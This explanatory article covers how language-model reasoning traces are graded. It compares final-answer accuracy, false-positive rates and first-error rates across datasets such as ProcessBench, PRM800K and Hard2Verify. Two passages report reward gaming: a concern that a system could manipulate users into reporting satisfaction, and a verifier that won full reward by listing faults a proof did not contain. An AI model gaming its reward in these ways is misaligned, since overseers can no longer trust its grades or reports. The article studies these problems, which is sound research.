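# Per-step error rates and final-answer accuracy in language model reasoning traces

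## Final answers, steps and the four ways they combine

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out a series of steps before giving a final answer. This written working is called a reasoning trace. People can judge traces by comparing the final answers with known solutions, which gives final-answer accuracy, or by checking the steps for mistakes, which gives some form of per-step error rate. The two measures can conflict because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a single mistake near the end of a long, otherwise correct solution can make the answer wrong.

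What counts as a step is a convention, and in mathematics it is usually a paragraph of the solution. An AI agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Its trace includes its messages and tool calls, and a step is usually one message from the model. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, caution that written steps do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, so a step error rate describes what the model wrote and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

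### One problem, four traces

A baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls. Two thirds of the rolls sell in the morning, and half of the rest sell in the afternoon. How many rolls are left at closing time? The right answer to this primary-school problem is 15. Here are four invented traces, with each new mistake marked.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rolls baked | 6 × 15 = 90 | 6 × 15 = 90 | 6 × 15 = 90 | 6 × 15 = 96 (mistake) |
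| 2. Sold in the morning | two thirds of 90 = 60 | half of 90 = 45 (mistake) | two thirds of 90 = 60 | two thirds of 96 = 64 |
| 3. Left at noon | 90 − 60 = 30 | 90 − 45 = 45 | 90 − 60 = 40 (mistake) | 96 − 64 = 42 (mistake) |
| 4. Sold in the afternoon | half of 30 = 15 | two thirds of 45 = 30 (mistake) | half of 40 = 20 | half of the morning's 64 = 32 (mistake) |
| 5. Left at closing | 30 − 15 = 15 | 45 − 30 = 15 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 42 − 32 = 10 |
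| Final answer | 15, right | 15, right | 20, wrong | 10, wrong |
| First error | none | step 2 | step 3 | step 1 |

Trace B swaps the two fractions but still gets the right answer, because selling half the rolls and two thirds of the remaining rolls leaves one sixth of them, whichever fraction is applied first. But anyone who used the trace to find how many rolls were left at noon would get 45 instead of 30.

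Trace C has one root error, meaning an error that does not follow from any earlier mistake. It is a wrong subtraction in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 apply correct arithmetic to the wrong number, so they are inherited errors, and correcting step 3 would correct them too. Trace D has three root errors: a multiplication slip, a subtraction slip and a misreading of "half of the rest". Correcting only the first would still leave the answer wrong because of the other two.

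Real traces like B can look odder than the invented example. Uesato and colleagues include one about a man who changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

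### Answer against steps

Sorting traces by whether the answer is right and whether every step is sound gives a table with four cells. Each cell's two-letter name stands for the number of traces in it.

| | Every step sound | At least one flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | RS (trace A) | RF (trace B), the false positives |
| Final answer wrong | WS (nearly empty) | WF (traces C and D) |

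A final-answer check distinguishes the rows but not the columns. Traces A and B therefore get the same result, and so do C and D, although one of the latter two needs a single repair and the other needs three.

The WS cell (wrong answer, sound steps) should be empty. If every step is sound and the last one states the answer, the answer should be right. When a trace lands there anyway, the answer check may be at fault. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common case, in which a model solves the problem but formats the answer differently from the reference, so the comparison fails it. A wrong reference answer would have the same effect, as would a length limit that cuts off a sound trace before it reaches an answer. The people who read the steps may also have missed an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 machine-written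 solutions in which experts marked the first error, excluded the few solutions that fell into this cell.

In practice, a wrong answer nearly always means that a step was flawed, but a right answer can follow from sound or flawed steps. Uesato and colleagues based their choice of metrics on this asymmetry. A school that uses a model to show pupils how to solve a problem can easily filter out traces that end in a wrong answer, but this filter misses flawed traces that end in a right one. Which column a trace belongs in depends on the rule for calling a step wrong, and that rule varies between labelling projects.

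### The rates in symbols

Let N be the total number of traces, one per problem, so that N = RS + RF + WS + WF. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the last answer matches the reference, whatever the steps look like:

final-answer accuracy = (RS + RF) / N

The false-positive rate is the share of right-answer traces that contain at least one flawed step:

false-positive rate = RF / (RS + RF)

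The false-positive rate is the share of right-answer traces that contain a flawed step. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 80 right, that 12 of those 80 traces contain a flawed step, and that all 20 wrong answers come from flawed traces. The false-positive rate is 12/80, or 15%. Dividing by all 100 problems gives 12%, which measures how often a user who poses a random problem will get a right answer from a flawed trace.

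Statisticians already use the name "false-positive rate" for a third quantity. If a right answer counts as a positive test result for sound reasoning, their rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of all flawed traces, 12/(12 + 20), or 37.5%. *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*, a review from a field that uses both quantities, gives both formulas and uses the name "false discovery rate" for the one that divides by all positive results. The false-positive rate in the literature on reasoning traces is therefore a false discovery rate in statistical terms. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, define it as a share of the traces with right answers. Uesato and colleagues use the same denominator but call the metric trace error rate. Their introduction describes it more loosely,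 as how often the model makes any mistake in its trace, so a reader who stops there will take it for a rate over all problems.

One good reason to prefer dividing by the number of right-answer solutions is that the resulting share does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the sample. Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, so the share of flawed solutions across their whole collection largely reflects that choice.

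Wang and colleagues also report what they call manual accuracy, the share of all responses that have a right answer and are free of false positives. It follows from the other two:

RS / N = final-answer accuracy × (1 − false-positive rate)

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

The first error is the earliest step that a judge marks as wrong. Zheng and colleagues write a solution as steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁ and record the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. They count from zero, so the error in trace C would be labeled 2. They stop at the first error because the correctness of later steps becomes debatable. For example, "half of 40 is 20" is correct arithmetic, but there were never 40 rolls.

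The first-error rate is the chance that a step is wrong, given that every step before it was sound. With T for the number of the first wrong step, counting from one:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Medical statisticians know this quantity as a discrete-time hazard, which *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the subject, defines as the probability that an event happens in an interval given that the person has survived to the start of it. To estimate it, count the traces that are still sound when they reach step t, and take the share that go wrong there. All four bakery traces reach step 1 unblemished and one fails there, so h(1) = 1/4. Three are left at step 2 and B fails, so h(2) = 1/3. Of the remaining two, C fails at step 3, and h(3) = 1/2. Trace A alone goes on to steps 4 and 5 without a mistake. Anyone willing to assume that the rate is the same at every step can pool the counts: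 3 first errors in 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 steps at risk, about 27%. (Under the same assumption, multiplying one minus the rate over the steps gives a rate for whole traces.)

Another way to measure per-step error is to divide the number of wrong steps by the total number of steps, but the result depends on which steps count as wrong. The four traces have 20 steps between them. Six of these contain a root error, meaning a new mistake rather than one inherited from an earlier step, which gives an error rate of 30%. If inherited errors count too, the total is 11 or 12 steps and the rate is 55% or 60%, depending on whether the last step of trace B counts as wrong. That step subtracts one false number from another and gets a true result. The first-error rate avoids this ambiguity, but it leaves out everything after the first mistake in a trace, including two of the three root errors in trace D.

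### What people do with the grades

Checking an answer takes almost no effort, since a program can extract the last number and compare it with the reference. Checking steps requires a reader who can follow the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level training and assigned at least three to every solution, but still had to provide reference solutions because the annotators hesitated over the olympiad problems. The difference in effort matters because developers use the grades to decide which of two models is better and to train the next one.

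Training on grades mostly means reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score r to each response, so that the probability of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers then use these scores as rewards to train the language model. Raters, or judge models used in their place, also compare finished models by how often one model's responses are preferred.

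For mathematics and code, developers can do without the raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first training stage in which the model had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared the answer with the reference. The only other reward was for the layout of the output, and the developers deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning.

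*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from the same company, introduced the algorithm. The model writes a group of outputs for one question. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that output. If the four bakery traces form one group, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every token in A and B therefore receives +1, and every token in C and D receives −1. This encourages the swapped fractions in B as much as the sound working in A, and discourages the two sound opening steps of C as much as the slip that follows them. Over many samples some of this should even out, because sound openings also occur in traces that succeed. Uesato and colleagues expect the problem to be mild in mathematics for a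 similar reason, since a wrong step there usually reduces the chance of a right answer. They worry more about domains where bad behaviour can raise the reward, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes the alternative, process supervision, in which a model trained to score each step (a process reward model) supplies a reward at the end of every step. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. This gives more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole output, but an error at step 3 still lowers the reward for tokens in steps 1 and 2.

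A whole-trace grade is a single verdict on a complete trace, and it can be based on more than the final answer. A rater who reads the working can fail trace B. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used two kinds of whole-solution labels in its experiments. One set came from comparing final answers, and another came from a large process reward model, which could mark down a right answer that rested on incorrect reasoning. More recent training methods use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which a model, called a verifier, grader or judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion on a list, and a weighted sum of those verdicts becomes the reward. Whether such a grade reflects the steps depends on what the criteria cover and how well the judge reads the response.

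Many tasks can only be graded on their steps, because they have no short answer to compare. A proof problem, for example, already states the conclusion, so only the steps are left to grade. A program can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score prose proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if fatally flawed. They trained a verifier to reproduce these scores and used its grade as the reward for a second model that writes proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an account of training a model for olympiad mathematics, uses the same three scores for the graded proofs in its training data.

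Shao and colleagues ran into the false-positive problem again in their verifier. They rewarded it for matching the expert's score, so it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while listing faults that the proof did not contain. They had to train another model to check whether the listed faults were real.

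## Marking the first error in a mathematical solution

To measure how often steps go wrong, researchers need solutions with the mistakes already marked. To build such a collection, they must divide each solution into steps, define what counts as an error, recruit annotators, decide whether to show them a reference solution, and handle disagreements. Any of these decisions can change the measured error rate.

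Zheng and colleagues documented in full how they built ProcessBench, which researchers still use as a benchmark, as in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026). Its 3,400 problems come from four older test sets: GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (harder problems, up to olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compared the final answers with the reference answers. The team selected 200 solutions with correct final answers and 200 with incorrect ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three sets.

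The mix of models differs between the four sets. Zheng and colleagues left out four of the weaker models on the two olympiad sets, and a code bug kept two of the stronger ones out of MATH. Comparing MATH with Omni-MATH therefore partly means comparing different groups of models.

### Dividing the text into steps

Language models usually leave a blank line between paragraphs, and the simplest convention is to treat each paragraph as a step. Zheng and colleagues found the paragraph breaks too erratic for this. Some solutions had a break after every short phrase, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones without changing the content. The model altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The reformatted solutions have about 5 steps on average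 for GSM8K problems and 7 to 9 for olympiad problems.

How a solution is divided into steps matters because the number of steps is the denominator of a per-step error rate. If a solution contains one mistake, 20% of its steps are wrong when the text is divided into five steps, and 10% when it is divided into ten. The first-error rate falls in the same way as the steps get shorter. The false-positive rate should not change, because it depends only on whether a solution with a correct final answer has a flaw anywhere.

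Some teams control how a solution is divided into steps while the model is writing it. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which introduced OpenAI's PRM800K collection of about 800,000 step labels, first trained its model to put each step on its own line. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had the model produce one step at a time by stopping it at each line break. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, asked models to enclose every step of a proof in tags and threw out responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

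Marking the first error doesn't work well for the long traces of reasoning models, which try an approach, recheck it, go back and start again. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected such traces in a dataset called DeltaBench. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and many of their paragraphs add little or nothing to the argument. The team split the traces at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. The average trace has 16 sections, and the longest has 53.

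Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, also object to splitting traces at blank lines, because this cuts through connected reasoning and produces too many steps to label. They had a language model re-divide about 2,000 long traces, merging related steps while keeping each unit distinct, and then trained another model on the result to write in such units. An error rate per section is not comparable with one per paragraph, because a section is longer, with more places for an error, and a single wrong line makes the whole section count as wrong.

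### Fixing what counts as an error

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, in which the solution misunderstands an idea or the problem itself
- completeness errors, in which a missing condition or justification affects the validity of the solution

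In one of their examples, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then applies the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and arrives at cos 28°. The correct value of n is 152. The label is 2, the position of the false identity counting from zero.

The list of error types is not exhaustive, and the team encouraged annotators to use their own expertise as well. Annotators did not have to record the type of error they found, because Zheng and colleagues considered the categories too hard to apply consistently, so the collection gives only the location of the first error. Two competent readers can disagree about what counts as an error, especially on completeness.

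PRM800K labels each step positive, neutral or negative. According to the labelling instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also makes progress. All other steps are negative. Read literally, these instructions make a correct step negative if its computation is hard to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a process reward model for several subjects, has a similar rule that explicitly labels a step "bad" if verifying it takes extensive effort. The main text of *Let's Verify Step by Step* instead describes neutral steps as ambiguous, for example because they are subtly misleading or make a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.

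In the main phase of data collection, 74.1% of the labelled steps counted as correct, and most of the remaining 26% must have been neutral rather than wrong. Labelling stopped at the first negative step, so a solution can have no more than one. With about 75,000 solutions and 800,000 labels, negative steps make up at most about a tenth of the total. Taking 26% as the error rate would therefore overstate it more than twofold.

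For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a dataset from GSM8K problems, some altered to ask for computer code or to hide one of the inputs and ask for its value. In their manual, a step is negative if it leaves the path to the correct final answer, and positive or neutral as long as that answer is still attainable. Redundant and repetitive steps are not errors.

Hard2Verify has the strictest rules, which Pandit and colleagues based partly on competition marking. It consists of solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. Annotators had to check that every theorem was applicable and correctly used, and to document every error, however minor. When a solution claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to confirm that it did.

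These instructions also specify which step to mark when the mistake is an omission, which the other rules leave to the annotator. If a proof as a whole omits a case, no sentence in it is wrong, so annotators mark its last step. If the omission affects an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that relies on it. The position of a first error can therefore depend on the marking convention, and a proof that goes wrong early by ignoring a case may not be marked until its last step.

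### Recruiting annotators and choosing what they see

ProcessBench's doctoral-level annotators had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. For PRM800K, applicants labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed people whose labelling quality fell too far. A 75% threshold allows a lot of noise in the labels, although applicants may have exceeded it.

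Tyen and colleagues used annotators without special expertise for their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake. Mistakes are easy to recognise in its five tasks, which include putting words in alphabetical order and tracking objects as people swap them. Hard2Verify, by contrast, used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of 510 hours across 200 solutions.

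The ProcessBench annotators worked with reference solutions, but the *Let's Verify Step by Step* team withheld them to avoid biasing labelers towards one route. Its labelers saw only the correct final answer, which could alert them to their own misunderstandings. Pandit and colleagues supplied the official solution with a warning that other approaches might be equally valid. According to the MR-GSM8K manual, some reference solutions contain faulty working even though their answers are right.

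Annotators with a reference solution may mark an unfamiliar but valid method as wrong, while those without one may miss an error in a problem they could not have solved. Knowing the correct final answer may also affect how closely annotators read. If a solution's answer is wrong, they know there is a mistake and can keep looking until they find it. Flaws are probably easier to miss when the answer is right, because annotators don't know whether there is anything to find.

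### Settling disagreements and discarding solutions

Three experts read each ProcessBench solution independently. If all three chose the same label, either the same step or "no error", that label stood. Otherwise the team added a fourth reader and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of solutions over the whole annotation process.

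The next table shows how quickly readers reached agreement on the solutions that remained. "Flawed" and "sound" refer to the final label.

| Test set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed five readers | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: needed five readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
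| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

These percentages overstate how often the experts agreed because they leave out the discarded solutions. Across all four sets, the first three experts, who each had doctoral-level training and a reference solution, gave the same label to about 66% of the solutions that remained. Counting the discarded 30% as disagreements lowers this to about 46%.

Readers agree less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because they must pick the same step out of perhaps eight or nine, rather than agree only that nothing is wrong. They can agree that a solution fails and still disagree about where.

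This also makes the discard rule remove flawed solutions more readily than sound ones. Suppose that five readers all find a solution flawed, but two mark step 2, two mark step 3 and one marks step 4. The rule discards the solution. If three readers had found no error and two had objected, the rule would have kept it as a sound solution. This imbalance probably lowers the false-positive rates that Zheng and colleagues report.

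People agree much more on easier material. For four of the tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues had at least three people read each trace and took the majority label. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. They had chosen the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, so this level of agreement is close to a best case.

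Of the 300 traces in the arithmetic task, 255 have a wrong answer, but annotators marked a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 traces have a wrong answer and no marked error. ProcessBench would have excluded these traces. They could not occur in MR-GSM8K, because a solution with a wrong answer is automatically labeled wrong and the annotator then has to find the first bad step.

Zeng and colleagues also handled disputes differently. Two people labelled each MR-GSM8K solution, and a supervisor reviewed any disagreement. Half of the solutions then went through a second round of checks, and the researchers themselves inspected about 10%. Contested solutions stayed in the dataset, but their final labels could rest on one supervisor's judgement.

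### Inserting errors instead of finding them

Researchers can avoid much of this work by creating the mistakes themselves, since they then know where they are. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. Five volunteers checked 10% of the results and judged more than 92% of these modifications correct and reasonable.

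Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to insert errors into training data. More than 90% of the data passed an expert check, but GPT-4 sometimes failed to introduce a real error. In one case, it changed 8/3 to 2 and 2/3, which is the same number, and labeled the change an error.

Pandit and colleagues raise the more basic objection that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. PRMBench solutions have an average of 2.1 faulty steps out of 13.4, with the first at about step 8. These figures describe what GPT-4o did when Song and colleagues asked it to add errors to solutions, so they don't measure how often or how early models go wrong unprompted. Because PRMBench overlaps with PRM800K, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves checkers trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison.

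### Seven datasets compared

| Dataset and source | Problems | Source of solutions | Label | Annotators | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, *Let's Verify Step by Step* | MATH | One model built on GPT-4 | Positive, neutral or negative, up to the first negative step | Labelers who passed a screening test | About 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions |
| MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues | GSM8K, some altered to ask for code or a hidden input | MetaMath-7B | First error and the reason for it | Two trained annotators per solution, plus supervisors | 2,999 solutions |
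| BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues | Word sorting, shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, bracket matching | PaLM 2 | First error | At least three non-experts per trace; mostly a program for bracket matching | 2,186 traces |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | First error, or none | Three to five doctoral-level experts per solution | 3,400 solutions |
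| PRMBench, Song and colleagues | Problems from PRM800K | Mostly correct solutions with errors inserted by GPT-4o | Every step, in nine test categories | GPT-4o, with five volunteers checking 10% | 83,456 step labels on 6,216 solutions |
| DeltaBench, He and colleagues | Mathematics, programming, science, general reasoning | QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and similar models | Every section: correctness, usefulness, reflection, change of strategy | Graduates with a Master's or PhD | 1,236 traces, 562 of them in mathematics |
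| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | 80 problems from ten recent contests | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Every step | 52 annotators, with three rounds of review | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions |

### How the label rules change the rates

Annotators of PRM800K, MR-GSM8K, BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench looked only for the first error, so their labels can be used to estimate the first-error rate but not to count the mistakes in a solution. Stopping at the first error can also make the data less useful for testing whether a checker can locate an error. Many PRM800K solutions end at their first wrong step, so a checker could identify the error from where the text stops. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 solutions in the PRM800K test data that were suitable for this kind of test.

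Annotators who label every step have to decide how to label steps that inherit an earlier error. Hard2Verify counts them all as wrong. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. The bakery solution has one wrong subtraction, at step 3 of 5, so 60% of its steps are wrong under the first rule and 20% under a literal reading of the second.

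Long traces need a further rule, because a model may correct its own mistake partway through. Yang and colleagues propose marking a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation) and right if it corrects the mistake or makes a fresh start without error (error cessation). If a model miscalculates in the first of five steps, uses the bad number in the second, and then goes back and does the remaining three properly, two steps are marked wrong. A rule that treated every step from the first error onward as wrong would mark all five. Under either rule the trace contains a wrong step, so it counts as a false positive if its final answer is right, even though the model corrected its mistake.

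Missing justifications and minor slips can affect which step is marked as the first error, even when nothing goes wrong later. In an invented example, the task is to find the largest possible product of two positive whole numbers that add up to 20. The right answer is 100. The table applies both the MR-GSM8K manual's definition, under which a step is wrong only if it leaves the path to the right answer, and Hard2Verify's strict rules.

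| Step | Right answer still attainable? | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numbers a and b, so a + b = 20. | Yes, sound | Sound |
| 2. 1 × 19 = 19 and 5 × 15 = 75, so the product always grows as the numbers get closer. | Yes, sound | Wrong: two examples do not prove a general claim |
| 3. The product is therefore largest when a = b = 10. | Yes, sound | Wrong: relies on step 2 |
| 4. This gives 10 × 10 = 100, while the runner-up, 9 × 11, gives 98. | Yes, sound | Wrong: relies on step 3, and 9 × 11 is 99 |
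| 5. The largest product is 100. | Yes, sound | Wrong: relies on step 3 |

The solution has no errors under the first rule, but under the second, four of its five steps are wrong, starting with step 2, and the solution is a false positive. Step 4 is disputable even under the lenient rule, because the MR-GSM8K manual also lists calculation errors as a reason to fail a step. An annotator who followed that list would mark step 4 as the first error. Under Zheng and colleagues' rules, the outcome would depend on whether readers considered the missing proof serious enough to affect the solution's validity, and three experts could easily disagree about that.

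The appropriate rule depends on the purpose of the solution. Someone who only wants the number can accept step 2, but a competition entry would lose marks for the missing proof. Pandit and colleagues count 78.5% of the samples in Hard2Verify as open-ended, against 10.3% in ProcessBench. Strict marking suits Hard2Verify better than ProcessBench, but it also means that a higher error rate in Hard2Verify does not necessarily imply worse reasoning.

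Error rates can also depend on whether redundant steps count as errors. PRMBench treats an unnecessary step as a fault that a checker should catch, even though it does not affect correctness. DeltaBench's annotators recorded usefulness separately from correctness and found that, on average, 27% of the reasoning in its long traces was redundant. Counting redundant sections as errors could therefore raise a long trace's error rate considerably, even with no additional false statements.

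### Which collections can give a natural error rate

A natural error rate is the share of steps or solutions that are flawed when a model answers ordinary problems and its outputs are not filtered. Most of these collections cannot provide this rate directly, because their builders chose the solutions for another purpose, usually to test or train checkers.

Balanced answers are the easiest obstacle to deal with. Let a be a model's final-answer accuracy and f its false-positive rate, and assume that every wrong answer comes from a flawed solution. Then:

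share of flawed solutions = (1 − a) + a × f

If the false-positive rate f is 20%, a collection with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has 60% flawed solutions. A model that gets 90% of its answers right, with the same f, produces only 28%. If the builders sampled fairly among the right answers, f is still usable, and anyone who knows the model's accuracy can use it to work out the model's overall share of flawed solutions. This applies to ProcessBench, MR-GSM8K and BIG-Bench Mistake, where 85% of the answers in the human-labelled tasks are wrong. The rates from MR-GSM8K and BIG-Bench Mistake each describe a single model, but the ProcessBench rate describes a mixture of models, balanced to avoid too many solutions from the weakest or strongest.

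Discarded solutions are harder to correct for. Suppose annotators discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions because they could not agree on them, and found 20% of the rest flawed. The true share of flawed solutions could be anywhere from 14%, if all the discarded solutions were sound, to 44%, if they were all flawed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have biased their collection by removing particularly challenging problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

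The selection went much further for PRM800K. In the main phase, the researchers picked wrong-answer solutions that their best process reward model had rated highly, because such solutions had to contain a mistake that the model had missed. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in a small first phase. Yet 74.1% of the steps in the main phase were correct, compared with 58.6% in the first. Labelers in the first phase had judged several alternative continuations at each step, so the step labels included many attempts that never became part of a finished solution. Neither step percentage estimates how often the model made mistakes in ordinary use.

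DeltaBench has a similar problem, because He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors before anyone read them. Its annotations can show what kinds of mistakes occur in long traces, but its share of faulty traces depends on that screening. PRMBench can't be used to estimate how often errors occur naturally, since almost all its errors are artificial.

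Hard2Verify comes closest. Pandit and colleagues took one solution per problem from each of three models, without selecting by answer or adding errors. They kept 200 of the 240 possible solutions after removing those with unsuitable formatting or degenerate output. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as wrong, including steps that inherited an earlier error. This is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for those three models on very hard problems under very strict marking, but a poor guide to easier work. The models date from 2025, and none of the other six collections contains anything newer.

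## How often correct answers rest on flawed steps

Most problems in Hard2Verify ask for a proof, so its labels can't be used to measure how often a flawed solution ends in a right answer. That requires problems with checkable answers and people to read through the solutions that got them right. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) examined 50 right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and found incorrect reasoning in only one. With so few solutions, the true rate could have been as high as about 11%. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues measured rates of 14.0% for one system and 3.4% for another on similar problems.

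### Rates on harder problems

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues published rates for four levels of difficulty, using the expert labels in ProcessBench.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With a flawed step | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (up to olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

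Each of these rates is a share of the correct answers alone, so having equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the collection does not distort them. The choice of models could matter more, since all are open models from 2024 or earlier. No model had a notably higher rate than the others, and every model had a higher rate on harder problems. So a different mix of the same models would probably have given similar figures, but later models might not.

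A bigger worry is that the team discarded roughly 30% of solutions. If they discarded the same share of correct-answer solutions in each set, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 66% for Omni-MATH and from 13% to 43% for MATH. These ranges overlap, so the discards could account for the whole difference between the two sets, but only if nearly all the discarded MATH solutions were flawed and nearly all the discarded Omni-MATH ones were sound, which is hard to believe.

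Solution length does not explain much of the rise either. Solutions to harder problems have more steps, and so more chances for error. But from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the average number of steps less than doubles, while the false-positive rate grows about fifteen-fold.

### What happens with many attempts

Wang and colleagues tested whether false positives become rarer when a model gets many attempts at a problem. They ran three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with up to 256 attempts per problem. They used 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and 90 from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers.

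In most of the methods tested, a reward model helped choose among the attempts. In the simplest, best-of-N, the reward model scores all N solutions and the highest-scoring one becomes the final response. Human readers then checked the chosen solutions and counted one with the right answer as a false positive if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical, calculation or conceptual error. They could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

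Automatic accuracy, which depends only on the answer, and manual accuracy, which also requires sound steps, both generally rose with the number of attempts. The gap between them persisted, and correct answers did not become more likely to rest on sound steps.

The problem was worst for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts gets the right answer. Automatic pass@N was far above automatic best-of-N, but the two were much closer once the readers had removed the false positives. A little algebra shows why. For a given problem, let p be the chance that one attempt reaches the right answer through sound steps, and q the chance that it gets there through a flawed step. If the attempts are independent:

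pass@N = 1 − (1 − p − q)^N

chance of at least one sound solution = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly (p = 0) but gets the right answer by luck in 1% of attempts (q = 0.01). With 256 attempts, the problem has a 92% chance of counting as solved under pass@N, even though the chance of a sound solution is still zero. Best-of-N is less affected because it submits only one solution, and a lucky one would have to outscore all the others to be chosen.

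Researchers often treat pass@N as an upper limit on what a model could achieve with better selection or further training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the real limit is much lower. However, their samples are small. A model's rate on AIME is based on at most 90 solutions, and only those with correct answers count. Wang and colleagues also did not test models that write long reasoning traces.

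### Grading every solution for four kinds of flaw

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues applied a much stricter standard in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (June 2025). Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by olympiad medallists. Proofs are hard to grade automatically, so each problem instead has a checkable answer, either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions.

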